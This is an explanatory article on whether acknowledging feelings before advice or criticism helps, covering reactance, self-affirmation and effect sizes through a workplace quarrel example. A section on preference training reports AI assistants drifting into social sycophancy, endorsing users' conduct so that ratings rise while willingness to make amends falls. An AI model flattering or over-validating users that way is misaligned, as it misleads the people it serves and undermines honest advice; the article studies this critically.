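# Acknowledging Feelings Before Disagreeing: What the Psychology of Criticism Shows, and How AI Assistants Turn It into a Formula

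## What is an acknowledge-then-advise reply?

In an acknowledge-then-advise reply, the writer first recognises what the other person feels, wants or worries about, and then gives advice, corrects a mistake or criticises something the person did. Researchers have studied the pattern in clinics, in classrooms and between friends, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT now produce it too. It rests on the idea that people take disagreement better from someone who has first shown some understanding.

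There is a real complaint behind the idea. In *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters*, a young person objects that "we all try to fix things rather than validate things", and explains that a helper who goes straight to the solution seems to treat the feelings as the problem. This suggests that problem-solving alone can hurt, but it doesn't show that a sympathetic opening makes the advice work. We need fairly exact terms to keep these two claims separate.

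Acknowledgment is wording that shows the writer has noticed what a person feels, wants or worries about. Validation is acknowledgment that also calls the feeling understandable. *What Students Want to Hear After Failure* includes a professor's version: "I can see why this is frustrating; that reaction makes sense." Endorsement is a judgement that the person's belief or conduct is right. The study of youth clinics defines validation as understanding and acceptance of someone's inner experience, distinct from agreement or approval. A reply can also acknowledge a feeling without validating it. *Unlikely Storyteller*, an analysis of medical advice written by language models, scores supportive statements separately from statements that a worry is legitimate, because a reply may contain either without the other.

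AI researchers often use "validation" more loosely. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, counted a reply as validating if it affirmed the user's perspective or behaviour. Sympathy for a feeling and approval of an act can both fit that definition, so an assistant's high "validation" score is hard to interpret without reading the replies.

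### Four replies to one message

Suppose Ruth spent two weeks on a set of sales figures, and her colleague Martin presented them to their director without mentioning her. That night she emailed Martin, called him a thief and copied in the team. The next morning she tells an AI assistant what happened, says she is still furious and dreading going into the office, and asks how to follow up on the email.

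The four replies differ only in their openings. Each gives the same advice: "Write to Martin today. Apologise for the wording and for copying in the team, then ask him for fifteen minutes to talk about who gets credit for the figures."

| Reply | Opening |
|---|---|
| Bare | None; the reply starts with the advice |
| Stock | "I'm sorry you're dealing with this. Your feelings are completely valid." |
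| Specific | "You put two weeks into those figures and then watched Martin present them without your name, and now you have to face a team that has read your email." |
| Endorsing | "You were right to call him out in front of everyone." |

A bare reply, which gives only the advice, commits the writer to that advice and to whatever it implies. Recommending an apology for an email, for example, implies that something was wrong with the email.

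A stock acknowledgment adds very little because it would fit almost any message. The one written to Ruth would work equally well in a reply to Martin, who has just read an email calling him a thief. The writer has affirmed Ruth's feelings without showing any sign of knowing what they are.

A specific acknowledgment mentions a detail from the person's message, so it can be wrong. Martin may have named Ruth on a slide she missed. The writer has only Ruth's side, and repeating it without qualification comes close to vouching for it. Adding "from what you describe" would make the statement more tentative. The opening in the table also doesn't validate Ruth's anger, because the writer never calls it understandable. Adding "Anyone would be angry at that" would do so. An acknowledgment can therefore be specific without being validating, while the stock opening is validating without being specific.

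In the endorsing opening, the writer judges the email itself, telling Ruth she was right to call Martin out in front of everyone. The advice that follows is word for word the same as in the other replies, but now it is hard to see why she should apologise for copying everyone in.

A good experiment also has to keep the advice constant. If the warm reply contains better advice, the experiment can't show whether people responded differently because of the warmth or the advice.

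### Face, and what follows the opening

The sting of advice is usually explained as a threat to face, which the sociologist Erving Goffman described in 1955 as the self-image a person wants others to respect. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and distinguishes positive face, the wish for affirmation, from negative face, the wish for autonomy and freedom from imposition. The advice to Ruth threatens both, because it implies that she behaved badly and tells her what to do with her morning.

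The openings in the table mostly address positive face. To spare her negative face, the writer would have to soften the advice itself, for example with "you might consider writing to Martin". *Explaining the Effectiveness of the Integrated Model of Advice-Giving in Supportive Interactions* reports an experiment that fits this distinction, in which participants read a conversation with a friend who gave advice. The placement of emotional support affected how much regard for positive face participants perceived, which in turn affected their responses to the advice.

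The opening may be followed by advice, a factual correction, or criticism of conduct. Advice concerns what Ruth should do next, and she can reject it without disputing any facts. It may also provoke reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that one feels is under threat. A factual correction, such as "Your name is on the last slide," has a right answer, which an opening that concedes too much may obscure. Criticism of conduct, such as "Copying in the team was unfair to Martin," concerns what Ruth has already done and touches her picture of herself as a decent colleague. For threats of this kind, psychologists have tried self-affirmation, the practice of reflecting on a valued part of oneself so that a threat to another part is easier to bear. An opening that helps with one kind of reply may not help with the others, so a finding about vaccine myths doesn't necessarily apply to a quarrel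 at work.

### What studies measure

"It worked" can mean at least five things. They run here from the weakest evidence that the disagreement got through to the strongest.

| Outcome | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Liking the speaker | She finds the assistant warm and trustworthy |
| Rating the message | She calls the reply helpful or convincing |
| Intending to act | She says that she will apologise |
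| Changing a belief | She no longer thinks that Martin left her name out |
| Changing behaviour | Martin receives an apology |

The order ranks evidence and does not trace cause and effect. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) describes the reasoned action approach, a standard theory in which beliefs about an action's consequences shape attitudes, which shape intentions. Belief ranks above intention here because giving up a grievance is harder than promising to apologise.

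Studies report such outcomes as effect sizes, mostly in one of two forms. One, called *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores typically spread around the average. If willingness to apologise, on a seven-point scale, averages 4.0 among readers of the bare reply and 4.6 among readers of the specific reply, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then *d* is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average reader of the specific reply would be more willing to apologise than about 69% of those who read the bare one.

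The correlation *r* measures how closely two measurements go together across people, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Suppose half of a group intend to apologise and half later do. If *r* is 0.42, then 71 of every 100 people who intended to apologise did so, as did 29 of every 100 who did not intend to. By the conventional benchmarks, which *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) uses, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the corresponding values for *r* are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

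### Why success on one outcome does not carry over to the next

Ruth may like the assistant and still find its reply useless. She may also rate the reply highly and be less inclined to do anything about Martin, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things.

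That experiment showed that ratings and intentions can move in opposite directions, but it varied endorsement, so it cannot show what acknowledgment does. In a companion experiment, the same researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that identical text came from an AI. The human label raised trust and quality ratings but had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

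People who rate a message as persuasive are often more persuaded by it, but this correlation doesn't show that the better-rated of two messages persuades more. Suppose three people rate a gentle reply 5, 6 and 7 for helpfulness, and rate their willingness to apologise 3, 4 and 5. Three others rate a blunt reply 4, 5 and 6, and their willingness 4, 5 and 6. Across all six people, ratings and willingness rise together (*r* is about 0.45), yet the gentle reply has the higher average rating (6 against 5) and the lower average willingness (4 against 5).

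Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real messages. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports the critics' argument but also cites longitudinal randomised research by Ma and colleagues, in which vaping-prevention advertisements that people had found more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping later.

People's intentions can also differ from their beliefs. Ruth might agree to apologise to keep the peace while still certain that Martin is a thief, or accept that her name was on the last slide and still refuse to write to him. Changing what people know or believe tends to have little effect on what they do. In a review of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), Albarracín and colleagues report that correcting misinformation about vaccines did not increase vaccination (the odds ratio was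 0.94, where 1 means no difference from people who received no correction). They call knowledge and beliefs "salient but ineffective" targets for changing behaviour.

Intentions do better, though behaviour changes less than intention does. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experimental tests in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions changed by an average of *d* = 0.66, and behaviour then changed by *d* = 0.36, a little over half as much. Studies that follow people over time without intervening also find that intentions partly predict behaviour. Conner and Norman put the correlation between intention and later behaviour at 0.42 across 465 studies, and a meta-analysis of exercise by Yang, Li and Liu (2025), *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41.

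Studies of intention are still useful. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results within 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation in persuasive messages, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This is compatible with Webb and Sheeran's result, because an effect can shrink between intention and action without changing which message works better. So if the specific reply strengthens Ruth's intention to apologise more than the bare reply does, that is fair evidence that it would also lead to more apologies sent, though probably by a smaller margin. Higher ratings for warmth or helpfulness would not support the same inference without further evidence.

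### Preference training and social sycophancy

Ratings matter for AI assistants in a way they don't for a friend or a doctor, because developers use them to shape the assistant. In preference training, human or automated judges compare replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the language model to make similar replies more likely. A judge who picks the stock reply to Ruth over the bare one does so without knowing whether Martin got his apology. Klem and Peters note that this kind of training can favour agreeable replies, and in *Social Sycophancy* Cheng and colleagues found that existing collections of such choices reward replies that protect the user's face.

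They call the excess social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's face too much, in ways that go beyond agreeing with stated facts. An assistant can do this even by contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them. It can also hedge where firm guidance is due, or accept a doubtful account of events without question. But the same words can be ordinary kindness, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detection alone cannot distinguish the two, because identical wording has different consequences in different contexts. "Your feelings are completely valid" does no obvious harm when advice to apologise follows it. It would be hard to defend if Ruth had asked whether to send a second email to the whole company and the reply had gone on to help her draft it.

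## Why do people push back against advice?

If an assistant declines to help Ruth with a second email and tells her to apologise for the first, she may resent the advice even if she half agrees with it. Psychologists usually explain this resentment with reactance theory, which Jack Brehm published in 1966. According to the theory, people resist the pressure in advice rather than its content, so a sympathetic opening would have to reduce that pressure for the advice to meet less resistance.

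### How the theory works

Brehm starts with the idea of a freedom, meaning any action, feeling or opinion that a person believes is open to them. The person must know about the option and feel able to take it. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) points out in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that nobody can threaten a freedom that a person doesn't think they have. Ruth asked how to follow up on her email, so she has probably already ruled out silence, and advice to write something takes little freedom away from her. But she may still see it as her choice when to write, how to word the message and whether to apologize.

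A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise. Ruth can still ignore the advice "Write to Martin today. Apologise for the wording", but it pressures her on all three of those decisions. The threat causes reactance, which should be stronger the more she cares about the freedom.

Reactance then drives her to get the freedom back. The direct way is to do the opposite of what the adviser wants, for example by sending Martin another angry email. Researchers call this a boomerang effect. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, give the example of underage American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Ruth might also respond indirectly, by deciding that the assistant knows nothing about offices, warming to the idea of never apologising, or enjoying a friend's story about telling off a boss.

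An experiment by Wright and colleagues (1992), described in Bessarabova's *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure* (2010), shows how much pressure can matter. Women read the profiles of two men and chose one as a possible date. With no advice, 56% chose the man the experimenter recommended to the other groups. When she said she liked him and he seemed cute, 86% chose him. When she said she didn't see any choice but to pick him, only 14% did.

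The women accepted a suggestion but resisted an order. The reversal may look more dramatic than it was, because they had only two men to choose from and could resist only by choosing the other one. Bessarabova notes that in some studies with finer measures of attitude, persuasion was weaker but did not reverse.

### Anger and negative thoughts

For decades researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects, because Brehm doubted that anyone could measure it directly. This made the theory too easy to confirm, since a researcher could blame reactance whenever a message failed.

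Dillard and Shen (2005) measured resistance to advice in two experiments, one about flossing and the other about student drinking. Some participants read a forceful message (in the flossing experiment, that not flossing was stupid and that they had to floss), and others read a milder one. The participants rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and wrote down what they had thought while reading. The researchers then counted the negative thoughts about the message.

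They compared four accounts of reactance: anger alone, counter-arguing alone, both with separate effects, and both so intertwined that their effects can't be separated. The intertwined account fit best for both topics, with anger and counter-arguing contributing about equally. Reynolds-Tylus reports that a later meta-analysis by Rains (20 studies, 4,942 people) supported the same account.

Anger at a message isn't enough to show reactance, because bad grammar can annoy a reader too. So researchers also ask whether the message seemed to threaten the reader's freedom, and they expect that perception to come before the anger and negative thoughts. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested this order against its logical alternatives in an online experiment with 955 people and found strong evidence for it.

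Ruth was already furious at Martin when she opened the assistant, so her anger isn't reactance to its advice. An opening that soothed that anger could still leave her annoyed at being told to apologise.

### How much persuasion does pressure cost?

Most experiments on reactance compare controlling language, such as "must", "have to" and "should", with suggestions such as "could", "perhaps" and "consider". *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and examined the whole sequence from forceful wording to a sense of threat, then to reactance and persuasion.

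In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova (2026) reports that the results supported each step, but the link from reactance to persuasion was relatively weak and results varied widely between studies. The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so deleting one "must" out of three won't necessarily make a message a third less irritating.

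A second meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), led by Jingyuan Shi and Zixi Li, covers 33 studies. Forceful language increased reactance overall (*r* = 0.20), including both anger (*r* = 0.21) and negative thoughts (*r* = 0.17). People who felt more anger were less persuaded (*r* = −0.23), as were people who had more negative thoughts (*r* = −0.18).

Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion through reactance. Through anger, the estimate is 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. Through negative thoughts, it is 0.17 × −0.18, or about −0.03. Adding the two would count their overlap twice, and even the sum, −0.08, is below the 0.1 benchmark for a small effect. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of −0.05 corresponds to a *d* of about −0.1. On the seven-point scale of willingness to apologise from the earlier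 example, with a standard deviation of 1.2, that would be about a tenth of a point.

This calculation assumes that reactance causes the loss of persuasion, but the experimenters could randomly assign only the wording, not the anger. Someone who already hates exercise may be both more irritated by a message about it and harder to persuade, which would make the second correlation too strong. The calculation also combines averages from partly different sets of studies, and assumes that the link between reactance and persuasion is the same for forceful and gentle messages. It leaves out all other effects of forceful wording, including that blunt instructions are easy to understand.

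The estimate doesn't support the stronger claims about pressure. *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's announcement of the second meta-analysis, says forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what a message recommends. But a negative correlation between anger and persuasion can simply mean that angry people were persuaded less. To show a boomerang effect, a study also needs a comparison group that received no message, as Bessarabova explains.

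According to the university's account, reactance was stronger when a message was only text, as most chatbot replies are, and when it concerned something people do repeatedly. People may therefore resist forceful advice about diet more than forceful advice about a single apology.

### Telling people that the choice is theirs

Clear instructions are useful, so researchers have looked for ways to give them with less pressure. Miller and colleagues (2007) gave college students a message urging them to exercise. For some students, it ended with "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself"; for others, it ended with a neutral line about the next part of the study. Reynolds-Tylus reports that the students who were told they were free to decide felt less threatened. But Bessarabova points out that Miller and colleagues did not examine whether being told this changed anyone's attitude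 to exercise.

Bessarabova, Fink and Turner (2013), in *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure*, measured attitudes in a recycling experiment with 143 people. Those who read a forceful message had less favorable attitudes toward recycling and weaker intentions to recycle than those who read no message. A line affirming readers' freedom to choose worked after the forceful message but not after a mild one.

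The evidence on mild messages is less settled. Reynolds-Tylus describes another recycling experiment by Bessarabova and colleagues (2017), in which the line reduced the sense of threat after a forceful message but had no effect after a mild one. In her dissertation, Bessarabova had reasoned that the line might help in both cases, since any attempt to persuade carries some pressure, but her results suggested that it might make a mild message less persuasive. Perhaps "it's entirely up to you" makes readers notice a pressure they hadn't felt, or makes the adviser sound indifferent.

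These three results share a lead researcher and a topic, so they are weaker support than three independent studies would be. Quick and colleagues (2015) found no benefit from a freedom-restoring line in radio advertisements for organ donation, but their line had fewer than ten words, while those in the experiments that found a benefit had more than fifty.

A shorter version does seem to work for requests. In the "but you are free" technique, the speaker adds to a request that the other person is free to refuse. Christopher Carpenter published a meta-analysis of the technique in 2013, and he and Pascual later compared it with plain and polite requests. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, report that in this comparison the requests with the added line seemed less threatening than either of the others and were associated with higher compliance. This is evidence about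 behaviour, but agreeing to a stranger's request is different from accepting that you behaved badly, so a similar line may not help people accept criticism.

An adviser can also offer a real choice. Bessarabova describes an experiment in which Heilman and Garner (1975) asked people to taste vinegar. Compliance was lowest when the researchers threatened a penalty for refusing and dictated which vinegar to taste. People who faced the same penalty but could choose among four vinegars complied as often as people who were promised a bonus and given the same choice. In Ruth's case, the assistant might offer a choice between an email and a conversation, which could reduce the pressure but would also change the advice.

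### What could an opening change?

Much of this research concerns the wording of the advice or the sentence after it. Two other areas of research come closer to acknowledging feelings before giving advice, but neither tests it directly.

Shen (2010) studied public service advertisements against smoking and drunk driving. Viewers who felt more empathy while watching showed less reactance and were more persuaded. According to Reynolds-Tylus, the reasoning behind the study was that sharing someone's feelings should reduce anger, and seeing their point of view should reduce counter-arguing. But these viewers empathised with the people in the advertisements. In a reply to Ruth, the assistant expresses empathy for her, and she may feel none for the assistant or for Martin. Shen's result therefore can't show that expressing sympathy makes advice easier to take.

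The other approach is to warn people that a message may feel pushy. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest telling parents, before a vaccination message, that they might feel their freedom to choose is threatened, and then explaining why the advice still makes sense. The warning is a kind of acknowledgment of how the reader may feel about the advice. For Ruth, it might be "You may not want anyone telling you to apologise to Martin right now."

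The results have been inconsistent. Richards and Banas (2015) found that such a warning reduced both the sense of threat and reactance. According to Reynolds-Tylus, a 2017 follow-up failed to repeat the result in one experiment, and in another the warning helped only when the message that followed was mild. The reader's temperament may also matter. *Freedom-prompting reactance mitigation strategies function differently across levels of trait reactance* reports an experiment with 230 people and a safe-sex message. A warning reduced the sense of threat among people who are generally quick to resist pressure, which indirectly strengthened their intention to have safe sex.

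The warning sometimes worked only before gentle advice, while the freedom-restoring line worked only after forceful advice. Perhaps an order contradicts a considerate opening, but a closing line can still soften an order the reader has just received. This is a guess, because no experiment described here compares the two directly.

Reactance theory predicts that acknowledgment should help where it makes the advice feel less like pressure, and do little if the advice stays controlling. After the specific opening, Ruth may feel that the assistant has understood her, but "Write to Martin today. Apologise" is still an order. "You'll want to handle this in your own way, but an apology to Martin could help" both recognises her wish to decide for herself and turns the order into a suggestion. If that version worked better, the softer advice alone might explain the improvement.

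An experiment to separate the two would need four replies, pairing either controlling or suggestive advice with or without an acknowledgment. It would also have to ask readers how much the reply threatened their freedom to choose. If acknowledgment made people like the reply more but left that sense of threat unchanged, something other than reduced reactance would have to explain any gain in persuasion. Reducing reactance alone would probably help only a little. On the rough estimate above, even an opening that removed all the extra pressure of forceful wording would recover only about a tenth of a point on Ruth's scale.

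### Advice from chatbots

Cox and colleagues tested reactance to chatbot advice with 158 people in the United States. Each participant imagined two situations, such as being about to order fast food despite having high blood pressure, or being about to take a plane after resolving to fly less. They told a chatbot what they intended to do, and it replied in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one made a suggestion, sometimes beginning "I respect your choice, but". The third expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself.

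| | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers describing no effect | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite style produced less anger than the direct style (*d* = 0.70) and less sense of threat (*d* = 0.77), and people rated it as more persuasive (*d* = 0.81). One participant reported wanting to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing its advice was correct. The bottom two rows come from written answers, which a researcher sorted without knowing which chatbot each person had used. These answers describe what people imagined they would do, and each person gave two, so the evidence is weaker than 316 answers might suggest.

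These differences are much larger than the rough estimate from the meta-analysis, but they aren't measures of the same thing, since people can rate advice as persuasive without changing their minds. Unlike the direct replies, the polite ones also used questions and tentative wording, and some gave reasons for the advice. Reasons alone can reduce reactance. In *Don't touch that dial*, a 2023 experiment on smart thermostats, people reported less anger and fewer negative thoughts when the system justified a change of temperature. So we can't tell from the chatbot experiment how much the words "I respect your choice" contributed.

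The slips complicate the theory further because people found their style about as threatening as the direct one, and it made them about as angry, yet they rated it more persuasive. Some participants liked its humour and apparent personality, which may have made up for some of the resentment. Several people found the polite style bland or scripted, and one expected to forget the advice.

It is also unclear whether people resist advice more or less when it comes from something that seems human. Cox and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice by Ghazali and colleagues, in which commands provoked more reactance when given as text than when given by a robot that used gestures and other non-verbal cues. But Roubroeks and colleagues, studying advice on saving energy and other sustainable behaviour, found more reactance when the adviser seemed more like a social being, particularly if its language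 was controlling.

People who resent advice less don't necessarily act on it more. Cox and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rea and colleagues with robots that encouraged people to exercise. Participants found the polite robots friendly, if sometimes disingenuous, but they felt more competitive and exercised harder with the impolite ones.

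## Does affirming or praising people first make criticism easier to accept?

Softer wording can make the advice to Ruth feel less like an order, but the advice still implies that she treated Martin unfairly. If she resists that implication, an adviser might try to strengthen her opinion of herself before criticising the email. Psychologists have tested this idea mostly with writing exercises in which people remind themselves of something they value. Teachers and managers more often use praise, which is closer to what an adviser can put in a reply but has weaker evidence.

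### How self-affirmation is supposed to work

The social psychologist Claude Steele argued in 1988 that people are strongly motivated to see themselves as "adaptively and morally adequate", a sense he called self-integrity. Harris and Epton (2009), in *The impact of self-affirmation on health cognition, health behaviour*, illustrate the theory with a smoker who reads about the risks of smoking. The information threatens her view of herself as a sensible person. She can restore her self-integrity by deciding that the research is exaggerated or by trying again to quit, though only quitting would benefit her health.

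According to Steele, her third option is to think about something unrelated that matters at least as much to her, such as being a good mother. She still smokes, but smoking now affects her overall opinion of herself less, so she can read the warning fairly. Similarly, Ruth might find it easier to admit that the email was unfair after thinking about how well she has looked after her father.

In the usual experiment, participants rank a list of values, such as religion, art or friendship. Half of them, chosen at random, write a short essay about their top-ranked value, and the rest write about why their lowest-ranked value might matter to someone else. Then, in what appears to be a separate study, everyone reads the same unwelcome message, such as one linking alcohol to breast cancer. Because only the writing task differed, researchers attribute any difference in the two groups' responses to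 it.

The pretence of a separate study seems to be important, because Harris and Epton report that self-affirmation appears to work only when people don't realise that it might influence their later judgements. A kind opening line may not have the same effect, since most adults have learned to expect a "but" after one.

Self-affirmation is also meant to make people fairer, not just more agreeable, so affirmed people should still reject a weak argument. Reed and Aspinwall (1998) tested this with a message about caffeine and breast disease that contained evidence both for and against a risk. Affirmed participants found the evidence for the risk more convincing than the evidence against it, while unaffirmed participants found the two equally convincing. The affirmed group seemed more open to bad news, but Harris and Epton point out that it may have been too hard on the reassuring passage, because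 the researchers had chosen passages that earlier readers judged equally strong.

The exercise doesn't necessarily make people feel better, either. In several of the experiments that Harris and Epton review, affirmed participants reported more negative feelings after the health message than unaffirmed participants did. They may have been frightened because they had stopped resisting the message. If so, a reader's comfort is a poor guide to whether they have taken in a criticism.

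### How much difference does it make?

*The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) pools 144 experimental tests of self-affirmation combined with health information. It reports separate results for accepting the message, intending to change and actually changing. The confidence interval in the last column is the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Tests | People | Average effect (*d*) | Confidence interval |
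|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

The first two effects fall below the usual benchmark for a small effect. A *d* of 0.14 would be about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale of Ruth's willingness to apologise.

The effect on behaviour is more than twice as large as the effect on intentions, which is surprising because behaviour changed only about half as much as intentions did in Webb and Sheeran's review. Different experiments contributed to each row of the table, so the behaviour experiments may have covered topics on which people are easier to influence. They were also small, with an average of 59 people, or about 30 in each group. In an experiment of that size, the difference between groups has to reach a *d* of about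 0.5 to be statistically significant. If researchers tended not to publish small experiments with weaker results, the average effect in the published ones would be too high.

A smaller meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), covers 16 studies in which people affirmed themselves before reading a threatening message. The average effects were 0.26 on intentions (interval 0.04 to 0.48) and 0.27 on behaviour (0.11 to 0.43). Among studies that measured both, those with larger effects on intentions did not have noticeably larger effects on behaviour. With so few studies, the analysis could have missed a moderate link. But self-affirmation may change behaviour in some way other than by strengthening intentions, though nobody has established how.

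The examples of behaviour in Vohs et al. (2013) include buying condoms and picking up a leaflet about health risks. These are real actions, but they are easier than giving up drinking or apologising to a colleague. There is some evidence of longer-lasting effects. Sherman et al. (2009), in *Affirmed yet unaware*, describe an experiment by Harris and Napper in which women who drank heavily wrote about an important value and became more open to information about the risks of alcohol. Some of the effects lasted at least a month.

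### When does it help, and whom?

Results vary a good deal between experiments. Ferrer and Cohen (2018) suggest that self-affirmation is more likely to change behaviour when people feel threatened, have the means to change, and affirm themselves at the right time relative to both. In their meta-analysis of health experiments, self-affirmation had a larger effect when these conditions were present. Ruth probably feels threatened, because the advice implies that she behaved badly, and she probably has the means to change, because she has Martin's email address.

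The proposal is plausible, but researchers can also use it to explain away almost any experiment that finds no effect, by supposing that the participants weren't threatened enough. Most of the experiments can't settle the matter because, as Harris and Epton note, researchers rarely measure the threat directly and usually infer it from differences in how affirmed and unaffirmed people responded.

Direct evidence about timing is mixed. David Sherman and Geoffrey Cohen, who developed Steele's theory further, argued in 2006 that self-affirmation could prepare people for a threat or repair the damage afterwards. *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) reports four experiments suggesting that it may work only before people begin to defend themselves. Ruth has had all night to work out why Martin deserved that email. By the time she opens the assistant, an affirmation may come too late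 to make her less defensive about it, although she hasn't yet begun to defend herself against the advice.

A later experiment found that the effect of self-affirmation depended on people's self-esteem, whether they did the exercise before or after reading the message. In *Understanding self-affirmation effects* (2021), 422 people read about the risks of heavy drinking. Some affirmed themselves by writing about a value or rating their own good qualities, while others did an unrelated task or nothing extra. Among people with relatively high self-esteem, those who affirmed themselves felt less discomfort, were less inclined to discount their own risk and accepted the message more than those who did not. Among people with relatively low self-esteem, affirmation had the opposite effect on all three measures.

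Perhaps thinking about your own merits helps only if you are satisfied with what you find. Most participants thought fairly well of themselves, so "low" self-esteem here often means lower than the rest, and the result may not apply to people with very poor self-esteem. Still, an average benefit can hide harm to some people, and an adviser who has read one message from a stranger can't tell whether affirmation would help or harm that person.

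### Political beliefs

Ruth is on one side of a quarrel. In that respect, her situation is more like a political argument than a health warning, and self-affirmation has worked less well in political arguments than with health warnings.

Early results were promising. *Bridging the Partisan Divide* (Cohen, Sherman and colleagues, 2007) reports three studies in which self-affirmation made people less resistant to evidence against their own side and less stubborn in negotiation. This happened only when the researchers had made people's political identity or convictions prominent. That fits the theory, because without such a reminder there should be little threat to relieve.

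In 2018 a group of political researchers began collecting experiments on self-affirmation, including unpublished ones. Eight teams contributed 11 experiments, the largest with 3,799 people. These tested, among other things, whether self-affirmation could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, correct false beliefs about political facts or soften hostility towards the other party. None of the 11 had results that fitted the theory.

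The teams also looked at people whom the topic should have threatened, such as strong partisans. On outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the extra effect of affirmation on these people averaged 0.00, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.006. This average combines different kinds of outcomes, so its precision is a little misleading, but there is no sign of a useful effect.

The teams adapted the earlier experiments' method to new subjects rather than repeating it exactly. They generally did not check whether the writing had affirmed anyone, because asking people about their self-worth can itself affirm them. So the exercise may have failed to affirm people, and the theory may still be right. But anyone using self-affirmation in ordinary disagreements would also have to adapt it, with even less control over the conditions.

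In an experiment by van Prooijen and colleagues (2013), self-affirmation strengthened environmental motives among people who already cared about the environment and weakened them among people who did not. Feeling better about themselves may help people listen more openly, but it also risks making them surer that they were right all along.

### When someone else supplies the affirmation

Most of this research resembles an acknowledge-then-advise reply less than it seems to. In the writing exercise, people choose the value themselves and write about it in their own words before they know that any criticism is coming. The subject is unrelated to the criticism. In a reply to Ruth, the assistant chooses the words and she only reads them. They usually concern the quarrel she asked about, and the advice to apologise follows in the next line.

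Acknowledgment before criticism may not affirm anything about the person receiving it. Even a specific acknowledgment, such as mentioning the two weeks she spent on her work, doesn't remind her that she is a good daughter or a loyal friend. Affirming openings in conversations about vaccines are different because they affirm the concern behind a mistaken claim.

Marina Mădăras, a computer science student, ran into this problem when designing a chatbot meant to make people with diabetes less inclined to hide lapses, such as missed medication, out of shame. In *To Deceive or Self-Deceive?*, Mădăras (2025) accepts that self-affirmation has to come from the person, and proposes that a chatbot can support it by recognising users' efforts and referring back to values they have already expressed. This would at least let Ruth choose the value. But encouragement can also replace the criticism. In one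 of Mădăras's examples, a chatbot replaces "You missed your medication again" with a message that the patient is making progress and could feel even better with more consistency. A patient could read that without learning that they had missed a dose.

Whether other people's kind words can have the same effect as self-affirmation depends partly on why self-affirmation works, and researchers disagree about this. *Self-affirmations provide a broader perspective on self-threat* (2015) offers one explanation. A threat temporarily dominates people's view of themselves, so Ruth sees herself mainly as the woman who sent that email. Thinking about other parts of her life restores the wider picture. The subject of the affirmation therefore matters a great deal, and Critcher, one of the researchers behind this account, writes that experiments have confirmed that affirmations are more effective when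 they concern a different area from the threat. On this account, an opening about the quarrel would keep Ruth's attention on the quarrel.

The rival explanation is more encouraging for kind openings. In *Why Does Writing About Important Values Reduce Defensiveness?*, people who wrote about an important value reported more love and connection to others. Among smokers, these feelings fully explained the writing's effect on whether they accepted that smoking was harmful, while their feelings about themselves did not. If connection matters most, warmth from another person might produce it directly. However, Harris and Epton point out that there were only 27 smokers, most of them light smokers, and say the finding needs repeating. The smokers' warm feelings also came from thinking about their own values, and a sentence of sympathy from a chatbot may not produce similar feelings.

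### Praising the wrong quality

In a few experiments, the affirmation is flattering feedback from someone else, which is closer to what happens in a reply. These experiments suggest that the subject of the feedback matters a great deal.

Blanton and colleagues (1997) had students make statements against funding for disabled students, which called their compassion into question. They then gave all the students positive feedback. Students told they were creative did less to justify what they had said, while students told they were compassionate did more.

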